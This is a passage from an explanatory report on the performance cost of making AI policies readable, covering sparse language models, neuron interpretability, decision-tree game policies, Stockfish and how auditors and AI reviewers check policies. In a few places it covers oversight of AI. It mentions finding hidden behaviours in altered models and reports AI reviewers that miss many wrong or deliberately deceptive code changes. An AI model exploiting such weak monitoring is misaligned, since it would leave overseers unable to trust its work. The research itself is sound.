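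*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in models with dense weights but a limit on how many neurons can be active at once. In 35 small models trained on children's stories, the loss fell steadily as the network became wider and as more neurons could be active.

Gao and colleagues could not keep their networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 85 million weights in its main layers, and some current models have trillions. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot feasibly be used to build readable frontier models or to explain an existing one completely.

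### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Their alternative is to keep the dense model and train a sparse model beside it. Before each attention or neuron layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one network and switch to the other partway through, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

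The team tested the bridge between the two models by editing the sparse twin. In the quote task, they gave both models a string that began with a double quote, changed the sparse channel that records the quote type, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, which needs a colon after it, also worked but had a weaker effect.

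Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They suggest training a twin only on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would need far less computing power than covering everything a frontier model can do. They also propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger ones.

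With a bridge, the dense model stays in charge and loses no performance, but the twin is only an after-the-fact explanation of it.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, convert an existing dense model into a sparse one. They replace each weight matrix W with the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B has only a few inputs and outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. They did this for all 48 matrices in the main layers of GPT-2 Small, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights, and then retrained those weights briefly. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model of the same sparsity trained from scratch. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

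That is a reduction of more than 99%, not counting the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2, which a laboratory that already has a dense model can ignore. The converted network is also much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. It keeps about a third as many weights as the original, while only one in 1,000 weights in theirs is nonzero. Yan and colleagues have also applied the method to one matrix of a far larger model, Qwen3.5-27B.

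### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

All of this work assumes that dense networks are too tangled to read directly. Researchers who shared that assumption often trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a model's computations can be described just as sparsely using its own neurons.

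In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. Many odd combinations of jobs can be explained by how the neuron changed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

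Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and another model could judge from the description alone, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. However, the passages it had to rule out were random, which made the task easier than if they had been near misses.

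In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

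If these findings hold, the factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to one method, and readability itself may carry a much smaller penalty. A developer could deploy its ordinary model with no loss of performance, and the only added work would be describing the neurons and checking the descriptions. Better engineering might even make networks more readable. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition network. At least 99% were readable after design changes that help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data.

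*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token when its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need about 79 hours to read the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

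The connections may also be hard to interpret even when the neurons are easy to interpret. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread describe "interference weights", strong links between parts that never interact on real text. A reader who saw such a link would suspect a function that doesn't exist. This may be one reason so few single weights in dense models passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, even if most neurons have one main function.

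The descriptions also depend on the text that researchers used to write and test them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Gao and colleagues did that on a small scale when they predicted the bracket failures. But they worked from the connections in a seven-node circuit, and a list of neuron descriptions would not have been enough.

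## How the cost changes as tasks get harder

A task can get harder in several ways, and readable policies cope with some of them much better than others. The heating controller, for example, would have more inputs in a building with 50 rooms. With a camera instead of an occupancy sensor, it would have to handle raw perception, finding the people in the picture before it could apply any rule about them. Underfloor heating that takes eight hours to warm a room would lengthen the horizon, which is the time between an action and its result. In a room without a sensor, whether a window is open would be hidden information. If the electricity supplier raised its price whenever it expected the boiler to run, the controller would have a capable opponent.

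### More inputs

The broadest evidence on how the number of inputs matters comes from Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study. The team distilled neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies of 15 types. Small policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17. No small policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables in which the player shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

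Small neural networks also failed at Seaquest, so part of the loss comes from keeping the policy small. Replacing a small tree with an equally small network probably wouldn't improve performance much.

This is a correlation across a limited set of tasks. A game with more input variables usually also has more kinds of object and more goals, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. Many of Seaquest's 180 variables presumably repeat the same facts for each shark, submarine and diver. To check whether any shark is near, an ordinary tree needs a separate test for each shark, while a program can loop over them.

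### Twenty switches

How complex a policy has to be also depends on its language. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and should run only if an odd number of them are on. Flipping any one switch changes the right action, so no branch of a decision tree can stop before it has asked about all 20. The tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, or 1,048,576. A program needs three lines:

```
run = no
for each switch:
    if the switch is on: change run to its opposite
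```

If all combinations of switches are equally likely, a leaf that doesn't check every switch is right half of the time, no better than guessing. A smaller tree with 1,000 leaves is therefore right at most 50.05% of the time. Its performance cost is 0.999, compared with zero for the program.

The choice of inputs matters in the same way. If an engineer adds an input for whether the number of active switches is odd, the tree needs only one question. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tested this in nine Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They normally gave their policies ready-made relations between objects, such as distances and speeds. Without these, trees did worse in six of the nine games, but neural networks did significantly worse only in Seaquest. Unlike a network, an ordinary tree can't recompute a distance from two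 positions.

### Mazes with short decisions

For one family of tasks, mathematicians have proved how the required tree grows. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, considered an agent that moves one step at a time along a grid and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, going around k rectangular obstacles. The grid may have two dimensions or more. For a grid with d dimensions, they proved that there is always an optimal tree with a depth of

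O(log k + 2^d)

where O means "up to a constant factor". The depth is the largest number of questions the tree ever asks before it acts. Its questions may compare weighted sums of the coordinates.

The proof starts by drawing a line along every edge of every obstacle and through the goal. These lines divide the maze into cells that are each completely open or completely blocked. Within an open cell, the order of the agent's steps doesn't change the length of its route, since two steps left and one step up make three steps in any order. Mansour and colleagues show that the agent can therefore always leave a cell at one of its corners without taking a longer route. At least one shortest route runs from corner to corner, so the policy only needs the distance from each corner to the goal.

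The tree first finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the list of lines, much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. It then compares the corners of that cell. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and the agent is at (2, −2). One obstacle covers x = 3 to 6 and y = −1 to 1, and another covers x = 1 to 3 and y = −6 to −3. The agent's cell covers x = 1 to 3 and y = −3 to −1.

| Corner | Steps to the corner | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
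|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −3) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The agent heads for (1, −1).

With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. The tree needs about eight questions to find the column, eight to find the row and three to choose among four corners. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only about one question in each direction, and the length of the route has no effect. Here, too, the number of inputs makes the policy complicated, because a cell has four corners in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and more than a million in 20.

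The paper's title is too strong for anyone who wants to read the whole policy. The theorem limits the tree's depth, which determines how hard it is to follow one decision. But a maze with 202 columns and 202 rows has 40,804 cells, and the tree in the proof has at least one leaf for every open cell. A person could follow any decision in about 19 questions but could not realistically read the whole tree. Mansour and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the smallest optimal tree, and they leave lower limits as an open problem, so a much smaller one may exist.

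The theorem also assumes a complete map, obstacles with sides parallel to the axes, and moves that always succeed. It still holds if every move has the same chance of leaving the agent in place, but it doesn't cover moves that can slip sideways, as on the ice in Frozen Lake.

### Seeing before deciding

All these policies receive named quantities, such as a position or a speed. A camera supplies only pixels.

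Ordinary code can sometimes handle pixels. *Learning Beyond Gradients* reports that Weng's coding agent, which wrote the Breakout program, also wrote one for VizDoom, a first-person shooter. The program uses colour thresholds to pick out monsters and supplies on the screen, and reads the player's health and ammunition from the game. It shoots monsters when it detects any, looks for supplies when the player is running low, and otherwise explores. In a battle scenario, it averaged 557 points over ten runs and never scored below 440, though Weng gives no network's score for comparison.

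The method works because a game draws its monsters in the same colours every time, whereas a real object's colours vary between photographs. Weng can't imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. This is one engineer's opinion from May 2026, based on work with GPT-5.4, and stronger models have come out since. But nobody has shown otherwise, and people spent decades trying to write image recognition rules by hand before neural networks took over.

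Weng suggests a division of labour in which small networks do the seeing and code makes the decisions. Delfosse and colleagues had already built readable Atari players along these lines:

1. An object detector turns each screen image into a list of objects, with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as the horizontal distance from the player to the nearest flag.
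3. A decision tree, copied from a small network with VIPER, chooses the action.

In most of their experiments, they skipped the first step and took the list of objects straight from the game's memory, using *OCAtari* (2023), a version of the Atari games that supplies it. With this near-perfect list, the trees did at least as well as image-reading networks in all nine games and slightly better in five, including Seaquest.

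That seems to contradict Kohler and colleagues' result for Seaquest, but a tree can beat a network without solving the game. Delfosse and colleagues trained their networks on 20 million frames, a tenth of the budget that later work on the same games treats as standard. People also helped the trees by removing irrelevant inputs. In Skiing, they added rewards for approaching the gates and for speed, and the trees reached human level while the networks, without these rewards, did worse than random play. Some of the trees' success therefore comes from human advice that the networks didn't get. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* also reports compact trees that match their neural teachers on a range of tasks, but this makes the trees only as good as those teachers.

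To imitate the mistakes real detectors make, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and randomly shifted the positions, typically by about three pixels. Networks that learned from these noisy lists did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The test didn't cover the trees, which may be more fragile because a small error can push a value across a threshold. The simulated errors are also fairly mild. If a detector misses a shark in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses the shark three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts. A real detector is more likely to miss the same unusual shark in every frame.

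An auditor who reads the tree can't see any of this. The rule "if a shark is near, move away" may be correct, but the submarine can still hit a shark that the detector didn't report. The object list can also leave out something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, the player has to find a way through a maze, and a list of moving objects doesn't describe the walls.

People can inspect even less of the system if a network also produces the policy's inputs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a network to compress four Atari frames, or 28,224 pixel values, into 16 features, which become the inputs to a readable policy. Sixteen inputs are few enough for a short policy, but these features are selected for their usefulness in playing, so they may not match anything that has a name.

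### Readable choices between unreadable skills

A policy can also be opaque at the other end, where it turns decisions into movements. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, divide the work in Seaquest among three neural networks, each trained for one skill: fighting enemies, rescuing divers or returning to the surface. A short rule list chooses a skill at every step:

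```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board: surface
else if an enemy is close:                   fight
else if a diver is available:                rescue divers
else:                                        fight
```

An earlier readable policy for the same game had to choose each movement itself. One of its rules makes the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth. The policy has 16 rules with 46 conditions in total. If a reader checks the rules from the top and each rule is equally likely to be the one that applies, a decision takes 23.6 checks on average. The four possible outcomes in the new list take one, three, four and four checks, an average of three.

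These figures count only the rule list, as Emunds and colleagues acknowledge. A reader can tell why the submarine is heading for the surface and what reward the surfacing network was trained on, but not how that network will steer. An auditor could confirm that the policy always surfaces when oxygen is low, but the rules don't show whether it will pass through a group of sharks on the way up. The division leaves the hard part of the game to neural networks, whose behavior no rule describes.

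The loss in performance seems small. Over six training runs, this kind of agent did better than ordinary networks in Seaquest, in points and divers rescued, and climbed higher in Kangaroo. The networks received the same lists of objects, but the new agents also had rules and a reward for each skill, which a language model wrote from the game's manual and people then corrected. Giving an ordinary network the extra rewards didn't help it catch up, so dividing the work into skills probably matters in its own right. Emunds and colleagues also tried a neural network in place of the rule list. It earned strong scores but coped less well when they simplified the games. They recommend the rule list, which they say doesn't sacrifice performance.

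They also tested a compromise in which several rules can apply at once and a network selects among the skills they allow. It takes even fewer checks, 2.5 on average. But when oxygen is low and a diver is within reach, the rules allow all three skills, so the choice depends on the network. This version therefore looks more readable than the rule list when measured by the number of checks, even though a reader can predict less of what it does.

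### Long routes and missing information

A long horizon becomes a problem when nobody supplies a map and the rewards are far apart. Length alone is not a problem, since in Mansour and colleagues' mazes a corridor of 10,000 steps needs no more questions than one of ten.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to cross dangerous rooms and collect keys, and scores no points for most of the way. Weng's agent tried a search that stored the situations it had reached, which reduced the explorer's distance to the key from 72 to 28, but the score stayed at zero. In a later run, the agent reached 400 points with a program that hardly reacts to the screen and mostly plays back a memorised route of 86 "macro-actions", each a fixed series of button presses, which together took 1,769 steps.

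Weng doesn't count this as a general policy for the game. It is about as easy to read as a policy can be, but a small change in timing or starting position would probably make it fail. Weng blames plain if-else rules, which make it hard to express a route that the explorer can rejoin after a mistake. A Python program can store a map and search it, so the loss seems to come more from failing to find a better program than from limits on what Python can express.

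When a task has hidden information, the policy needs memory, and the performance lost by making it readable depends on how much it has to remember. On the Karel staircase, remembering one action was enough. In the card game Hanabi, where there is a long history of hints to remember, the best programs lost about 11% of the network's advantage over random play. Training can also add hidden information to a task that has none. Kohler and colleagues showed in 2026 that this happens when a decision tree learns directly from rewards, and they expect the same difficulty with short programs and with trees that test weighted sums.

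### Two ways to judge a chess position

The longest record of play against capable opponents comes from chess. Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins computer championships, chooses a move by trying out sequences of moves and replies and then assigning a value to the resulting positions. For three years, it contained both a hand-written and a neural version of the component that assigns these values.

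Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, published when the engine added the neural network in August 2020, describes its two ways of calculating the value of a chess position. Experts built the hand-written evaluation from chess concepts and tuned it in test games. The network uses basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand, and was trained on the values of millions of positions. Both evaluations worked with the same search, so comparing them involves fewer confounding factors than most such comparisons.

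Stockfish's neural network at first added around 100 Elo points, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. By the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points lower can expect to score 36% in a match, and one rated 250 points lower can expect 19%. The network is stronger even though it roughly halves the number of positions Stockfish can examine per second.

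Neglect of the hand-written code may explain part of the growth from 100 to 250. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note explaining its deletion, says the developers had kept the code "in frozen form" since the network's first release, while they improved the network. According to the note, the code was probably the best of its kind, but it made up about a quarter of the program and added little to its strength by then. The program still used it when one side was far ahead in material, because speed mattered more than accuracy there, and this was worth about two Elo points. In Stockfish 16.1, a second network took over the quick evaluation of these positions.

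The network has kept improving. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more. Nobody at the project maintains the hand-written evaluation, so it would probably trail by more than 250 points today. But nobody has tested it in the current program, and some of the gains may come from better searching.

Thinking time matters too. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each version in games at three speeds. Version 11 was the last without a network.

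| Version | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (January 2020) | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| 12 (September 2020) | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
| 18 (January 2026) | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |
| Gain from 11 to 12 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| Gain from 11 to 18 | 395 | 244 | 225 |

The gain from version 11 to version 12 is nearly twice as large in short games as in very long ones. A program that looks further ahead may depend less on judging each position well, so an owner could use more computing power to recover some of the performance lost to the readability requirement. The smaller gain in long games could also be due to draws, which are common in slow games between strong programs and push their ratings together. The versions also differ in how they search, so the network doesn't account for the whole gain.

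As with Weng's planning program for the Ant robot, a person could not have worked out Stockfish's next move by reading its hand-written evaluation. A chess player could have checked each concept in the evaluation, but not the values of all the positions Stockfish searched to choose a move. Version 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. The 250-point loss therefore came from keeping one component readable, while the policy as a whole remained unreadable. That loss might still have been acceptable for some uses, because a program 250 points below the best would beat any human player.

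### A scaling law that nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured a general law for how the performance loss grows as tasks get harder, but there is some partial evidence. Gao and colleagues measured how circuits change with the size of sparse language models, which covers one form of policy and one kind of task. Vos and Verwer tested decision trees on two frozen lakes of different sizes. The best trees they found with three questions per decision lost 0.04 on the lake with 16 cells and 0.32 on the lake with 144. The second figure is only an upper limit on the smallest possible loss, because the solver ran out of time.

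An experiment that measured such a law could go like this:

1. Choose a family of tasks with one dial, such as the number of sharks in Seaquest, and keep everything else the same.
2. At each setting of the dial, train a neural network until more training no longer helps.
3. Search for readable policies of many different sizes, using several methods and many random seeds, and calculate the performance cost of each.
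4. Find the smallest size that keeps the cost below some limit, say 0.05.
5. Plot this size against the dial. Then repeat the whole procedure with another dial, such as the time between rewards, and with another form of policy.

Here are three made-up results for step 4, in leaves of a tree or lines of a program:

| Sharks | Grows in proportion | Grows exponentially | Stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
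| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 8 | 40 | 640 | 10 |
| 16 | 80 | 163,840 | 10 |

In the first case, a patient auditor could keep reading the policies for a while as tasks got harder. In the second, readable policies would soon be impossible, however good the training methods became. The task with 20 switches can fall under either the second case or the third, depending on whether the policy is a tree or a program.

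Parts of this experiment already exist. Ringer and Tokic record the return after every cut as they prune a tree, which produces the whole curve for step 3 on a single task. Hu and colleagues control the size of their scheduling programs by setting a maximum depth. They proved that greater depth allows stronger policies, but limited it to four because people find large programs hard to understand. They say the right depth should depend on how complex the real problem is, but they cannot say how strongly.

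If the measured performance loss grows with the number of sharks, good small policies may no longer exist, or the training methods may no longer find them. Telling these two explanations apart would be the hardest part. An exact solver can find the best tree at the easiest settings and show how far the other methods fall short of it, but this check isn't possible at harder settings.

Researchers would also need to check the measure of size against human readers. They could show people the policies, ask what each one will do in a new situation, and record how long they take to answer and how often they are right. Repeating this at every setting of the dial would show when people can no longer predict the policy.

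## What auditors find when they read a policy

A readable policy that performs worse than a neural network is worth having only if readers find faults in it that ordinary testing would miss. The clearest successes come from researchers reading policies they had trained themselves, and experiments with larger groups have been less encouraging.

### The wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues read a decision tree trained on the Atari version of Pong and found that it largely ignored the ball. It compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height is nearly as useful as the ball's. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the steadier signal.

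To test this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The tree's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary networks that play from the screen image. The researchers say this weakness was previously unknown, although Pong is one of the most familiar tests in the field. Importance maps of the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The researchers fixed the problem simply by removing the opponent from the inputs, and the resulting policy could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

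Ordinary games would never have exposed the fault, however many were played, because the opponent always follows the ball in them. Someone could have found the fault by hiding the opponent, without reading the tree, but Delfosse and colleagues thought of that test because they had read it.

Their work on Kangaroo makes a weaker case for reading policies. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The agents scored well but never finished the level. Anyone could have seen that by watching a game, even if the policy was unreadable.

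### Checking every case by machine

An auditor can also give the policy to a solver, a program that either finds a situation in which the policy breaks a stated rule or proves that none exists. Bastani and colleagues used one to check that a policy for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, never let the ball get past the paddle. The policy was a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests.

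A game can go on forever, so the solver needs a way to cover it in a limited number of steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it can travel down and back up within 40 steps. If the ball always returns to the upper half, the same argument applies to each following set of 40 steps.

The solver found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand, found the region where the tree chose a bad action, and added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the problem. After either repair, the solver proved that the policy never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

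The network that the tree had copied did not fail in this case, so the copying probably introduced the fault, though the network may have had other faults that nobody found. Both policies had perfect returns, so the readable tree showed no measured loss in performance despite its fault.

For the Atari version, Bastani and colleagues had no exact description of how the game works, so they couldn't prove that the policy wins. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before the policy chose a different action, and timed this calculation for five game states.

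| Policy | Time per state |
|---|---|
| VIPER tree, 769 nodes | under 3 seconds |
| DAgger tree, 7,967 nodes | 36 to 40 seconds |
| Neural network | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and one unfinished after an hour |

The larger tree has about ten times as many nodes and took about 13 times as long to check. Checking time grows much faster with size for networks. Kohler and colleagues timed checks on small networks of different sizes, and their results agree with earlier theoretical work in which the time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They left out trees because trees need different software, and they object to Bastani and colleagues' comparison for the same reason. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the solvers.

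Auditors still have to decide what to check. For a spacecraft landing, a useful question is whether the policy could ever push the craft towards the ground when it is already close to landing. Kohler and colleagues used 500 random questions per task, and they call designing questions that cover all the risks an open problem. A solver would have detected the Pong tree's dependence on the opponent's paddle only if someone had already suspected it.

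### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for balancing a pole, and asked them to work out what each policy would do in five situations. Participants finished faster with the tree and the rule list, and rated both as more usable and easier to interpret. The differences were clear even with 15 people. The true differences may be larger, because Silva and colleagues had simplified the network to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

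The study measured speed and opinion, but a person can follow a policy quickly without noticing that it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well people could follow a model and notice its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, but some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs or eight.

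The two-input formula adds $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw it predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did. The paper's test statistics imply an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price is far too high. If seeing the formula helps people catch errors, the estimates of those who saw it should have differed more from the model's price. The table gives approximate effects, again calculated from the test statistics.

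| Experiment | People who used a model | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 998 | worse by 0.2 standard deviations |
| Prices scaled to the US average | 598 | worse by 0.3 |
| People gave their own price first | 802 | no clear difference |
| No warning | 397 | worse by 0.4 |
| Warning that the apartment is unusual | 403 | no clear difference |

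Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula drew attention away from the apartment. The warning restored that attention, and pricing the apartment before seeing the model may have done so too. In the first two experiments, people had also just guessed what price the model would predict. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed well, which may have left them with too high a number in mind.

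This is evidence against expecting a clerk with a transparent score to catch its mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about auditors. The participants were members of the public who judged one apartment at a time, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. The one successful audit in these experiments was by the researchers, who were experts searching for a weakness. They saw how much the model added to the price for a bathroom and designed an apartment that it would misprice. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model.

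### Opaque models that people understood as well

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, questioned whether the models usually called readable or opaque deserve those labels. They ran two studies with 168 people each. School staff worked with models that predict which students will fail, and people from the property business worked with models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. The models labeled readable were a decision tree and a weighted sum. The one labeled opaque was a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, shown either alone or with a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

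Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the input that mattered most to the model overall. Their performance on these tasks did not differ significantly between the readable and the opaque models. Participants found the readable models more confusing. Many who saw the tree named the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Each category had 160 answers per task. If about 70% were right, the margin of error on a difference between categories would be around ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either category. Every participant, including those who saw the opaque model alone, also received an overview that ranked the model's inputs by importance. With that list and some experience of schools, a teacher can often guess that a student with several past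 failures will get a bad prediction, without knowing how the model works. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording of the second task confused some people.

Still, the studies show that calling a model "interpretable" doesn't guarantee that people in the relevant job will understand it better. They also show that the best opaque and readable models were less than one percentage point apart in overall accuracy. But on the housing data, the opaque model was 7% better on the quarter of houses ranked highest, which is what matters to an inspector who can visit only a quarter of them.

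### Reviewing code written by AI

Policies written in Python by language models can run to hundreds of lines, and the people who would read them are already short of time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent on each review rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A common response is to have a second language model read the policies.

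Shen and colleagues tested how well that works. They gave three Claude models 90 proposed changes to Django, a widely used web framework. AI agents had written the changes, and all had passed the benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. The figures were 65% and 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 78% and 51% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

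Shen and colleagues report that stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django changes that pass the standard tests. At that rate, 167 of every 1,000 such changes would be wrong. Opus at high effort would let through 75 of these along with about 760 correct ones, reducing the share of wrong changes from 17% to 9%.

The figures may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting those changes may have been reasonable. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through an AI reviewer.

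A reader also has to know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions. Claude found textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When the bug depended on specialist knowledge and Claude had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five runs on a function that used the wrong interpolation method, Claude criticised an assumption about sorting but declared the code correct. Delfosse and colleagues had an easier task with their tree, because it is common knowledge that a Pong player should watch the ball.

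Language models read code that people would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. One praised a criticism based on the paper's scripts and said a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find it. Another accepted such a criticism but admitted they had not gone through all the code. A third used Claude Code, another AI tool, to check a criticism of this kind. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often the AI reviewers were right.

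### Policies that only a machine can check

A tree with 7,967 nodes isn't auditable because no person could read and check it, although a solver can answer a question about it in 40 seconds. A program that only another language model would read in full isn't auditable either.

A person can still confirm some of what a machine reports. If a solver or a language model reports that the paddle misses a certain ball, anyone can start the game from that position and watch. A report that finds nothing is harder to interpret. When a solver finds nothing, no case breaks the rule, provided the description of the task is right. That description can be quite limited. For example, Bastani and colleagues' proof that a pole stays up covers ten time steps and uses simplified equations of motion. But an engineer can read and dispute those assumptions, even if nobody can read the policy.

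A language model's clean report is only an opinion, and Opus at high effort gave clean reports to 45% of the wrong changes. Such reports may be even less reliable if the code's author wants to hide something. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge identified deliberately deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of 55.4%.

It seems reasonable to count a solver's proof as an audit of one stated property, and a language model's review as a way to find cases for people to check. Neither makes the policy auditable by humans. A solver doesn't need the policy to be readable. It can check trees quickly because of their structure, so an owner who wants only proofs can use a much larger tree and probably give up less performance.

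### Counting faults instead of nodes

Researchers usually plot performance against the number of nodes or lines, but an auditor wants to know how many faults a given loss of performance would help to find. To measure this, researchers could plant known faults in several policies for the same task, give each to a separate group of auditors for the same amount of time, and count what they find. One group should be able to run its policy but not read it, since testing alone will catch some faults. These results are made up:

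| Policy | Performance cost | Faults found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Network, tested but not read | 0 | 5 |
| Tree with 60 leaves | 0.05 | 6 |
| Tree with 15 leaves | 0.10 | 16 |

Choosing the smaller tree lowers performance by 0.10 and reveals 11 more faults, while choosing the larger tree lowers it by 0.05 and reveals only one more. A chart of performance against number of leaves can make the larger tree look like a sensible compromise because it omits the faults found.

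Bell and colleagues come closest to drawing this chart. They plot each model's accuracy against the share of people who completed a task correctly, but the tasks don't involve finding faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used far larger samples and measured whether people corrected a real error, but they deliberately gave every group almost identical predictions, so their experiments can't show how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. Shen and colleagues compare the faults that reviewers catch with the price of each review, but their reviewers are language models and all the code is in one form.

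The result would depend on the choice of faults, because planted bugs may be easier to find than those that training produces, such as the Pong tree's reliance on the wrong paddle. A fair test would include both kinds and also count false alarms, since an auditor could catch every fault by objecting to everything.

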